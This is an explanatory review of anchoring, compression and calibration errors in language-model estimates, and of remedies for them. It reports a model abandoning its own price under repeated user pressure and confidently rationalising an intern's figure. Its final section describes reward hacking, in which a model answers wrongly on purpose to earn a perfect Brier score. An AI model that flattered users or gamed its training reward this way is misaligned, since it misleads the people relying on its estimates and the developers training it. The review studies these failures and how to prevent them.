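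The researchers ranked components and connections by how much they seemed to contribute to the anchor's effect. They then set only the top-ranked ones to their values from the control prompt, set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt, and measured how much of the anchor's effect disappeared. On a scale where 1 means that even a very small set removes the whole effect, connections scored 0.84 to 0.97 and components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend more on pathways through the model than on a few biased components.

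About two thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low anchors, and the connections found with one type of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This suggests that each model uses largely the same pathways for both high and low anchors.

The pathways carried over less reliably between the base and instruction-tuned versions. For low anchors, the top 5 per cent of connections in the base Qwen model removed 92 per cent of the effect in that model, while the top 5 per cent from the instruction-tuned version removed only 29 per cent. The pathways for high anchors transferred better. Anchoring is present before post-training, but post-training seems to change which pathways matter most.

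The location of the important connections also differed between model families. They were in the earlier layers of Llama, as Huang and colleagues' results would suggest, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen. Anchoring may therefore be shallow only in some models.

Finding the pathways doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a model that weighed numbers sensibly would also need pathways to carry them. A more informative experiment would compare a random number with the same number from a reliable source. If both had the same effect through the same pathways, the model would probably be ignoring the source.

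### How much does the anchor contribute to each answer?

*Anchors in the Machine* measures the anchor's contribution using only the model's outputs. It divides each prompt into four parts: an opening scene, a question about whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor, a request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. The experiment adds the anchor to every combination of the other three parts and records the change in the log-probability of each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The average change is called the Banzhaf value, after a measure of voting power.

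In six small, older models, high anchors mostly raised the expected answer, but the anchor's Banzhaf value didn't always rise with it. In GPT-Neo-125M, the expected answer often rose while the Banzhaf value fell.

This mismatch is less puzzling given that the study averages the Banzhaf values over all 101 possible answers, which removes the information about direction. If an anchor raised the log-probability of every answer by the same large amount, its average contribution would be large but the model's estimate wouldn't change. An anchor that made high answers more likely and low answers less likely would raise the estimate, yet its average contribution could be zero. The study doesn't claim to have found the mechanism behind anchoring.

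### Do models store numbers on a compressed scale?

A model internally represents each token as a long list of numbers, and researchers can measure how far apart the lists for different quantities are. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) did this for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The distances followed a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are about as far apart as 100 and 200. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) had also found a compressed scale and compared it to the logarithmic number line that some psychologists believe people use.

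*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) seems to conflict with this, but its tests recovered the logarithm of each number from the model's internal values, not the number itself. Cacioli argues that the findings are compatible because a simple linear method can still recover the values from a smoothly compressed scale.

People and models may have developed similar scales independently, because both encounter small numbers much more often than large ones. In 500,000 web documents, Cacioli found that the frequency of a number *n* was roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−0.77</sup>, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. When small quantities are more common, an efficient system should represent them more finely, and a logarithmic scale does so. The compressed scale was already present in the base version of Llama, so post-training didn't create it. But Cacioli never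 varied the frequencies during training, so the cause remains unproven.

A logarithmic scale doesn't by itself compress a model's estimates. Going from 25 to 50 grams of food is the same distance on the scale as going from 200 to 400, so a model using it could still double its calorie estimate whenever the weight doubles. To produce the errors in the calorie experiment, the estimates must also be pulled toward a remembered value. The scale might explain why blending the logarithms of the remembered and computed values described those errors well. It might also help explain why high anchors have more effect, since 150 is closer to 100 than 50 is on a logarithmic scale. No one has tested either explanation.

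Models may not use this structure where it is clearest. Cacioli altered the models' internal values along the direction that represents size, then checked whether the models' comparisons of two quantities changed. In an early layer of Llama, this had about four times the effect of altering a random direction. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had only 1.2 times the effect. A clear pattern inside a model doesn't prove that the pattern affects its answers, though Cacioli's method might have missed more complicated uses of the later layers.

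### Which explanation fits which error?

Different processes can produce the same numbers, so similar answers aren't enough to establish a cause. Ma and colleagues fitted a shrinkage formula to models' estimates. The formula gives a straight line, but a network that had learned too flat a slope or copied people's compressed guesses would also produce one. Because a good fit is consistent with all three explanations, they also needed their test with blurred images.

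Anchoring on numbers that a prompt describes as random is best explained as a by-product of how the model works. Sensible inference can't justify using such numbers, and models are known to repeat irrelevant parts of their prompts. Imitation of people may contribute, since people anchor on random numbers too, but no experiment has isolated its effect. When a number comes from a document or a user, sensible inference could explain some of the movement toward it.

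The way the models work also best explains two errors in problems that supply all the information. Qwen3-8B often answered Bayesian word problems with a number from the story, which looks more like repetition than human base-rate neglect. In the calorie experiment, three of the four models with severe compression scaled their estimates almost correctly once the prompt included the food's energy density. This is hard to explain if the compression came from a mistaken belief about food learned from people.

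Training text probably matters most when a model has to supply the facts itself. When a question about social norms named no country, the models' answers were closer to American values than to global ones, as one would expect if American sources are overrepresented in the training text. The small differences the models estimated between countries could also come from a shortage of text about other societies, or from sensible caution where information is scarce.

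The cause of hedging in forecasts is still unclear, because either human feedback during post-training or averaging several forecasts could produce it. Comparing single forecasts from the same model before and after reinforcement learning would directly test the effect of post-training.

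## What are the risks of relying on model estimates in high-stakes decisions?

The main risk is that a model's estimate looks like an independent judgement when the model has partly repeated a number or opinion the user supplied, or has pulled its estimate for an unusual case toward the average. Users can influence the estimate without noticing, for example by mentioning an asking price, a colleague's diagnosis or their own guess. If they treat the answer as confirmation, they may become more confident in a mistake. However, professionals working without a model also make mistakes, and in some tests they make more than models do.

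### When the user suggests a price

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* measured how much a suggested price changes the price a model recommends. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, two smaller commercial models, to price a new premium T-shirt, and collected more than 350,000 recommendations. The product brief gave a unit cost of $12 and a price range of $40 to $95 for similar shirts. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 for Claude and $58 for GPT-5.4 Mini.

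Some prompts added a sentence saying that someone, such as an intern, a manager or a consulting firm, had suggested a particular price. When the suggestion was about 20 per cent above or below the model's usual price, the results imply an anchoring index of 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini. When it was about 55 per cent away, the index falls to 0.14 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT-5.4 Mini. It makes sense to give less weight to less plausible prices, and Claude also sensibly moved further toward a suggestion from a well-known consulting firm than toward one from an intern.

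The models behaved differently when the suggestion came after they had answered. The researchers asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and then stated the suggested price and its source. If the model didn't adopt that price, they repeated the suggestion up to four more times, more assertively each time. The table shows how often each model ended up recommending exactly the suggested price.

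| Suggested price (Claude / GPT-5.4 Mini) | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6% | 100% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
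| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude also stopped giving much weight to the source. After one challenge, it adopted an intern's $78 in 95 per cent of conversations and the consulting firm's in nearly 100 per cent. In one conversation, Claude recommended $48 and then switched to an intern's $160. It justified the new price by reclassifying the shirt as a luxury item, and warned that $48 would undersell it. A manager who read only the final answer would see a confident argument for $160 and no sign that the number came from an intern.

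Whether Claude was anchoring on the number or deferring to the user, the result is equally misleading for someone who wants a second opinion.

### Earlier scores and opening offers

Companies increasingly use models to grade text written by other models, and the grader may see the score from an earlier round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark.

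Across 185,271 valid grades, this information lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's average by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. Relative to the spread of each model's grades, the largest effect was 0.71 standard deviations, in Llama 3.2 3B. The share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Shifts of less than one point changed so many pass/fail results because the researchers had chosen texts of moderate to good quality, which tend to score near the pass mark.

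The large number of grades makes the results precise for these 20 texts, but it provides weaker evidence about other texts. The effect may also not be ordinary anchoring. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same reduced grade whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so it may have been reacting to the news that the text had already failed. On a summarisation task, however, higher earlier scores did lead to higher grades.

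An opening offer can also anchor the price a model agrees to. Takenami and colleagues had pairs of models negotiate as buyer and seller over 161 products. When they told the seller to open above its target price, the final price rose by an average of 26 to 44 per cent of the gap between the two sides' targets, depending on the model. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. Raising the opening offer from $2,550 to $2,750 raised the final price from $2,150 to $2,450.

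Part of this effect could be reasonable, since a high opening offer is some evidence of what the seller will accept. The instruction may also have made the seller bargain harder throughout. The buyers' reports would not have revealed the problem. In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers examined, GPT-4o as the buyer reported more satisfaction when the seller had used the tactic, even though prices were generally higher.

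Warning the buyer about the tactic reduced its effect in all four main models but did not eliminate it in any. The tactic affected the reasoning model o1 as much as GPT-4o without a warning, and about a third less with one. Reasoning may therefore help a model more against a tactic it knows about than against one it has to notice for itself.

### Diagnoses, legal claims and investments

In medicine, the anchor is often a diagnosis rather than a number. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used GPT-4o mini to play the patient in 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. Six models from 2024 each questioned the patient over three rounds and then chose one of four answers. In the biased version, the patient believed a wrong answer and emphasised whatever seemed to support it, but did not leave out the contrary evidence.

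This lowered accuracy from 82 to 74 per cent for GPT-4o, from 73 to 66 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 64 to 25 per cent, the level of random guessing, for GPT-3.5. In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. The fall in accuracy is better evidence that the patient misled the models, because there were only three wrong answers to choose from and the patient believed the most plausible one.

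A doctor's diagnoses can also influence a model's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some doctors pasted in their own diagnoses along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. Each percentage comes from only 29 cases, but the gap is far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

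The way someone tells a story can have a similar effect, even without suggesting an answer. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold 1,000 exam cases in different voices without changing the clinical facts. In one case, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia, when the account was in a clinical voice, but 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia when the voice reflected the patient's cultural background. Larger models were more accurate overall but no less sensitive to the voice.

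Models can also anchor on their own first answer. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that kept a diagnosis of infection through three rounds of evidence and missed a relapsed bone marrow cancer, although molecular data pointing to the cancer were available. This is a single case, so it doesn't establish how often the error occurs.

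These medical experiments test diagnoses, and none measures how far a suggested number changes a probability or a drug dose. They also use prepared cases, so they can't show how often patients are harmed.

The legal risk is mostly inferred from other fields. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* notes that people anchor in courtroom sentencing and property valuation. A lawyer who asks a model to value a claim will often mention the amount demanded, and because a damages award, like a price, has no single correct value, the model can easily generate reasons for a figure close to the demand. But an experiment on T-shirts doesn't show how large the effect would be on damages or sentences.

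*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* cites work by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which models stuck to their initial judgements of investments despite contradictory evidence. Claude, by contrast, readily gives up its price. An investor therefore can't assume that a model that resists new evidence will also resist the investor's own view.

### Why compression does most harm to unusual cases

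Shrinkage toward the mean changes estimates least near the mean, where most cases are. A model can therefore have a small average error and still fail in the unusual cases where people most need advice.

Suppose a hospital asks a model for each patient's risk of a serious complication and admits anyone with a risk of at least 20 per cent. This threshold makes sense if sending home a patient who develops the complication is four times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. The average risk among 1,000 patients is 4.1 per cent, and the model's estimate for each patient is halfway between their true risk and that average.

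| Number of patients | Risk supported by their records | Model's estimate | Decision based on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3% | 3.6% | Send home (correct) |
| 80 | 10% | 7.1% | Send home (correct) |
| 20 | 30% | 17.1% | Send home (wrong) |

The average estimate is exactly right, the average error is about one percentage point, and 98 per cent of the decisions are correct. But the model misses all 20 patients who should be admitted, about six of whom will develop the complication. A model that overestimated everyone's risk by two percentage points would have twice the average error but make no wrong decisions.

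The hospital could compensate by lowering its threshold to about 12 per cent, but only if it had measured the compression. If the records were too vague to support a risk of 30 per cent, an estimate of 17 per cent might be the best available. The hospital would then need another test for these patients, because a better model couldn't recover information missing from the records.

The same problem affects a lender valuing an unusually large house or a relief agency looking for the worst flood damage. An overall accuracy score would do little to reveal it, just as the results for ordinary portions did not reveal the severe compression in the food-energy experiment.

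### From the user's guess back to the user's decision

The final decision depends on how far the user follows the model. Psychologists measure this with the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A weight of 0 means the person ignores the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopt it completely. If the advice is independent of the person's own estimate and equally accurate, a weight of about 0.5 is sensible.

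Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then two weeks later with estimates from an image-reading AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Accuracy improved overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert replaced a correct answer with the AI's wrong one. People can give AI advice even more weight when it comes from two sources. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, ran a forecasting game with 69 participants and found that those who saw two AI recommendations gave only about a third of the weight to their own first judgement.

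These weights become a problem if the advice already contains the user's guess. Let *g* be the guess, *m* the estimate the model would give without seeing it, *a* the pull of the guess on the model and *b* the user's weight on the advice. The final estimate is then

$$g + b(1-a)(m-g)$$

Suppose a doctor at the same hospital guesses that a patient's risk is 12 per cent, and the model would estimate 30 per cent without seeing the guess. If the doctor includes the guess in the prompt, and *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the model estimates 21 per cent, the doctor settles on 16.5, and the patient goes home. If the doctor leaves the guess out, the model estimates 30 per cent, the doctor settles on 21, and the hospital admits the patient. The doctor gives the model's estimate the same weight in both cases. Including the guess also halves the apparent disagreement from 18 points to 9, which may make the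 doctor more confident in an estimate that is too low.

This calculation combines weights of roughly the size found in separate experiments. Everett and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trial comparing doctors who consulted the AI first with doctors who first gave it their own diagnoses. Overall scores were similar, but the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The difference could have arisen because the other doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI's advice, or because those doctors were reluctant to revise an opinion they had already written down.

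Experiments show that wrong advice can badly mislead people. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with an "AI estimated malignancy risk". For cancers, early-stage residents recommended the right management in 92 per cent of cases when the estimate was sound and 48 per cent when it was deliberately wrong (25 decisions each). Advanced residents did about equally well with either kind of estimate.

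*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. When supposed AI suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent of mammograms correctly, down from 80 per cent, and very experienced ones rated 46 per cent correctly, down from 82 per cent. Showing the model's reasoning may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers from a model often left doctors' diagnoses unchanged or made them worse, and revealing its reasoning didn't reduce the effect.

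Models that influence people in a laboratory don't always influence real decisions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot's assessments produced no detectable systematic change in doctors' notes. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but comparing notes could miss a few serious errors. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants found AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but donated no differently from people who received no advice. Donations depend on values as well as facts, so people may defer more when they want an estimate. The early test on Metaculus forecasters also found no significant influence from models.

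### Why a second model may repeat the error

A second model may fail to catch the first one's mistakes because it may share the same weaknesses. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* includes a test on 222 marketing messages that an older Llama model had sorted into the wrong category, out of three. Without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 corrected only 22 per cent of them and made the same mistake as Llama on 66 per cent. This means that 84 per cent of GPT-4.1's mistakes matched Llama's, whereas about half would have matched if the two models' mistakes had been unrelated, since each message had two possible wrong categories.

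When the prompt included the old label, GPT-4.1 corrected 11 per cent of the messages and repeated the mistake on 82 per cent. A second model is therefore a weaker check if its prompt includes the first model's answer. Even a new conversation won't help much if the user pastes in the same misleading account, as the dementia case suggests, or if the models tend to make the same errors, as they did on the Fermi problems.

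A second model can still help if it is better at the task. Zuo and colleagues gave the records of their biased consultations to o1-mini, a reasoning model, and had it make the final diagnosis. This raised accuracy by 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the original models. A model that weighed the evidence more carefully could reach the right diagnosis because the records still included the evidence against the patient's belief, which would not have been possible if the patient had left that evidence out.

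### Are unaided professionals any better?

A biased model estimate can still be better than the judgement it replaces, and doctors who don't consult a model can still anchor. According to one estimate in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites retrospective research in which biases contributed to about three quarters of real diagnostic errors.

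In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with conventional resources scored 75 per cent on a scale that covered their reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. Those who consulted the AI after making their own diagnoses scored 82 per cent, those who consulted it first scored 85, and the AI alone averaged 87. Although the AI often echoed the doctors' own diagnoses, in the group that consulted it second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 per cent of cases and fell in only 8 per cent. But these were written cases in which someone had already taken the history and ordered the tests, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

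Models don't have this advantage in every task. Judging by the newsvendor experiment, a shop could make worse decisions if it replaced its manager with GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

The value of advice also depends on how often it is wrong. The early-stage radiology residents chose the right management in 77 per cent of cases with sound estimates and 45 per cent of cases with wrong ones. Every case came with an estimate, so their unaided accuracy is unknown. If it were 65 per cent, the estimates would improve their decisions overall only if more than about 62 per cent of the estimates were sound. A model could easily meet that standard for ordinary patients and fail it for unusual ones, so a hospital would need to check the two groups separately.

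## Can prompting, calculation or training remove the biases?

Calculation removes some of these biases almost completely, and keeping a number out of a model's input prevents anchoring on it. Prompting is much less reliable. Training has made small models better at weighing evidence, but the experiments so far don't show that it can remove anchoring without also teaching a model to ignore useful numbers.

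### Telling the model to resist the anchor

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) tested four such instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 12 questions from an online prediction game. One question asks for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. The prompt gives the temperature at the same time the previous Sunday, 68°F, and then a named person's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. Lou and Sun treat these predictions as expert opinions.

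The table shows the average anchoring index for each instruction, calculated from the average answers they report.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions made a worthwhile difference. It may be sensible for a model to move somewhat toward an expert's prediction, but not after the user has asked it to ignore that prediction. It is less surprising that step-by-step reasoning failed, because a model can reason carefully from a bad starting point. Reasoning helped with food portions and Bayesian word problems, where the model had the right inputs and needed to combine them.

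Newer models may follow an instruction to ignore a number better than GPT-4 did. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates hardly moved toward numbers that the prompt described as random, even without an instruction to ignore them.

General advice about good judgement has had mixed results too. Bini and colleagues told models from 2023 and 2024 to think of themselves as rational investors, which made their answers slightly more rational. Versions of the instruction that added useful information didn't work. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues found that debiasing prompts greatly reduced three models' habit of picking the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy by 4.4 per cent on a set of judgement tasks that included anchoring and base rates.

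### Showing a high and a low anchor together

Lou and Sun had more success when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. In 8 of the 12 questions, the predictions lay on either side of the answer GPT-4 gave without them, and its answer changed little. For the Ottawa question, it went from 68 to 68.5. In the other four, the predictions didn't cancel out. GPT-4's answer rose from 16 to 22 in one of them and from 6 to 10 in another.

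GPT-4 may not have learned to disregard the predictions, since a model that simply averaged 60 and 76 would have answered 68 and looked unbiased.

The method is also hard to use on purpose, because the user has to know roughly what the model's unanchored answer is to choose numbers on either side of it. A user who knows that could just use that answer. Showing both figures makes more sense when they already exist, as when a buyer and a seller have each obtained a valuation, though both valuations could still be too high.

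### Asking for five answers instead of one

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making several guesses and averaging them. Jhang tested a version of this in which the model gives five estimates in a single reply, each with a weight, and software calculates the weighted average. One question describes a keen birdwatcher and asks how likely it is that he drives a lorry for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.9 per cent.

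The effect on anchoring depended on the model. In Qwen3-8B, the mean anchoring index for random numbers fell from 0.946 to 0.338. In gpt-oss-120b, it rose from 0.039 to 0.197, so the gap between its answers after high and low anchors grew from about 3 per cent to about 17 per cent. These are descriptive averages, and Jhang doesn't identify the cause of either change. One possibility is that Qwen3-8B, which had been copying the anchor, was less likely to copy it five times, while gpt-oss-120b, which had shown little anchoring, had more chances to include the anchor.

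In a later experiment, Jhang compared asking for several estimates with asking for several weighted estimates. Requesting weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points on Bayesian problems and by 2.05 points on problems about combining two groups' success rates. It also widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. Once a model had produced its estimates, using the weights instead of counting every estimate equally changed the results by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from the request changing the estimates themselves.

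The order of the answers may also matter. In a pilot with four Bayesian stories, GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 10.9 points with one estimate to 19.3 with five. It fell to 7.3 when the model had to give one estimate before listing five in ascending order. Four stories are too few to establish a rule, but in this pilot a small change of format affected whether asking for five estimates raised or lowered the error.

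### Keeping the anchor out of the prompt

An application can prevent a model from anchoring on a number by withholding the number. Jhang cites work by Christian and Mazor (2026) that distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from preventing its access to it. The difference mattered in the medical trial by Everett and colleagues, where the model often repeated the doctors' diagnoses despite being told to analyse the case independently first.

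When the anchor is the user's own guess, the application can store the guess, send the model the case without the guess, and record the model's estimate before showing either figure to anyone. Ordinary code can then combine the two. Suppose the model estimates that a roof repair will cost £9,000 and the owner guesses £6,000. If the owner's squared errors are on average twice as large as the model's, and their errors are unrelated, the owner's guess should get a third of the weight, which makes the combined estimate £8,000.

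Asking the model to reconcile the figures would be riskier. Claude Haiku 4.5 often replaced its own price with the user's after a single challenge, so the application should at least save the model's original estimate.

Withholding a number from the model is harder when the number may be relevant. A house's asking price can anchor an estimate, but it also contains information about the house's condition that the listing may leave out. An application could first get an estimate without the price and then decide how much weight to give the price. Withholding the number also doesn't reduce the pull toward a typical value.

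### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Code is the best remedy for errors in combining known numbers. In the calorie experiment, multiplying a food's energy density by its weight outside the model removed the compression. The same approach works for base-rate neglect and conservatism when the numbers are given in the problem. The model extracts the base rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate from the text, and code applies Bayes' rule.

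The model can still pick out the wrong numbers. In the clinic problem, if the model recorded the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent instead of 10, the code would return 91 per cent instead of 50. But a user can check three inputs against the text much more easily than a single unexplained probability.

Code can't supply an unknown input. If the model has to guess how often a rare disease occurs, any error in that guess will carry through to the answer, even if the arithmetic is exact.

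### Recalibrating on cases with known answers

If a model's estimates are too compressed or too extreme, a developer can collect cases with known answers and fit a correction:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = a + b \times \text{estimate}$$

A *b* above 1 spreads the estimates out and a *b* below 1 pulls them together. Extremizing has a similar effect on probabilities, but works on the log-odds scale. In the hospital example, the model placed every patient's risk halfway between the true figure and the average of 4.1 per cent. Doubling each estimate's distance from the average would correct this completely. A patient with an estimate of 17.05 per cent would get 4.1 + 2 × (17.05 − 4.1), or 30 per cent, which is the risk the records support.

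This works because the model's estimates still distinguish the patients. Suppose instead that the model gives 17 per cent to two patients whose records support risks of 4 and 30 per cent. Any formula that uses only the estimate must give both patients the same corrected figure, so it can make the average right but can't identify which patient is at higher risk.

The correlation *r* between the estimates and the truth shows how much a linear correction can achieve. After the best possible correction, the remaining error is

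$$\text{mean squared error} = (1-r^2) \times \text{variance of the true values}$$

For the estimates of social norms in different countries, the average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 imply that recalibration would leave 89 to 95 per cent of the variance. For the same reason, recalibration did not remove the error that copies of a model shared on individual Fermi problems. Reducing that error requires better evidence or a better model.

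Anchoring can destroy information as well. If a model moves a known fraction *k* of the way from its own estimate to an anchor, the original estimate is

$$\frac{\text{anchored estimate} - k \times \text{anchor}}{1-k}$$

With an anchored estimate of 110, an anchor of 150 and a *k* of 0.2, the formula gives an unanchored estimate of (110 − 0.2 × 150)/0.8, or 100. With a *k* of 0.95, it magnifies any random variation in the answer twentyfold. If a model copies the anchor exactly, the formula can't recover the unanchored estimate.

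In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used known outcomes to correct the probabilities that models gave before seeing new evidence, then changed the odds in the models' later estimates by the same factor. For example, if an initial estimate of 20 per cent should have been 10 per cent, the correction multiplies the odds by 4/9, from 1/4 to 1/9. Applying the same factor to a later estimate of 50 per cent lowers it to about 31 per cent. They found evidence that this recalibration made the models' estimates more consistent with Bayes' rule.

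Recalibration left the influence of the user's opinion almost unchanged. Stating that opinion shifted GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.398 before recalibration and 0.402 afterwards. This is expected, because the method multiplies the odds with and without the opinion by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same.

### Training on an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Training might improve judgement in tasks that can't be reduced to a formula. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to teach models to learn from evidence over five rounds. In each round, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user and then saw which one the user preferred. These choices gradually revealed how much the user cared about price, duration, stops and departure time.

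A simple program could solve this task optimally by keeping a probability for every possible set of preferences and updating it with Bayes' rule. The researchers compared training on the flights users preferred with training on the program's recommendations, many of which were wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often each model recommended the right flight after five rounds. Random guessing would score 33 per cent, and the Bayesian program scored 81 per cent.

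| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models learned more from wrong guesses than from correct answers because the Bayesian program's guess depends only on the evidence so far, and a model can learn how the guess follows from that evidence. In the first round, the prompt contains no information about what the user wants, so the model can't work out the correct answer.

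The skill carried over to new tasks. On hotel recommendations, Gemma's accuracy was 37 per cent before training, 66 per cent after Bayesian training on flights and 53 per cent after training on the correct flights. On a web shopping task with real products, the scores were 54, 73 and 61 per cent, in the same order. But both tasks still involve inferring preferences from choices, so the results don't show that the training would reduce anchoring or help with a medical base rate.

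Calculation helped in this task too. When Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences and had a program choose the flight from those ratings, the program's choices were generally better than the models' own recommendations.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the Bayesian-trained Gemma matched the ideal program's choice 84 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers. To explain the difference, they examined the internal values of both models. The Bayesian-trained model's values contained a more accurate record of the user's likely preferences. Copying that record into the other version improved its choices, but not to the same level. Bayesian training therefore seems to have improved both what the model inferred about the user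 and how it used the inference.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Reinforcement learning doesn't require an ideal program for the model to imitate. The model outputs a probability, and training reinforces answers that earn a high reward. The reward has to be highest, on average, when the model outputs the true probability. Scoring rules with this property, such as the Brier score, are called proper.

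Honest reporting gives the lowest expected penalty under the Brier score. The expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the true probability and *p* is the reported one. The model can't change the first term, which depends only on *q*, and the second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the true probability is 70 per cent, a report of 70 has an expected score of 0.21, while reports of 50 and 90 both have an expected score of 0.25.

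If the training penalty were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome, the model would learn to report every probability above 50% as 100%. For an event with a 70% chance of happening, a report of 70% would receive an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 100% would receive 0.30.

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with this kind of quadratic reward. The model estimated probabilities from tables of past cases, weather descriptions and clinical notes, all built so that the researchers knew the true probabilities. Training made the estimates more accurate in all three settings, but the model's decisions did not always improve as much. For example, when asked in a separate conversation whether to issue a hail warning, it didn't reliably act on the more accurate estimate.

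Rewarding only the decisions had the opposite result, with the model choosing better actions but its stated probabilities improving only slightly. Splitting the training examples evenly between the two goals improved both the actions and the probabilities. The gains extended to error penalties not used in training, but Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for each setting and leave transfer between subjects to future work.

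Some recent models may need little of this training for simple problems. GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly errors on the simplest tables. With reasoning off, it chose the action that fitted a stated probability only 87 to 90 per cent of the time.

### How a model could exploit the reward

A proper scoring rule is risky when a model reports confidence in its own answer, because the model can influence whether that answer is correct. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. This may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Under a reward labelled "Brier Score", a small Qwen model answered only 0.13 per cent of a set of mathematics problems correctly, with almost no calibration error.

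*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer and then subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model has a probability *c* of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

$$c - c(1-c) = c^2$$

A deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so a model never gains by giving one instead of trying to be right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the method depends on the penalty having a limit. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no limit. If it replaced the Brier score, a model with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, and would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

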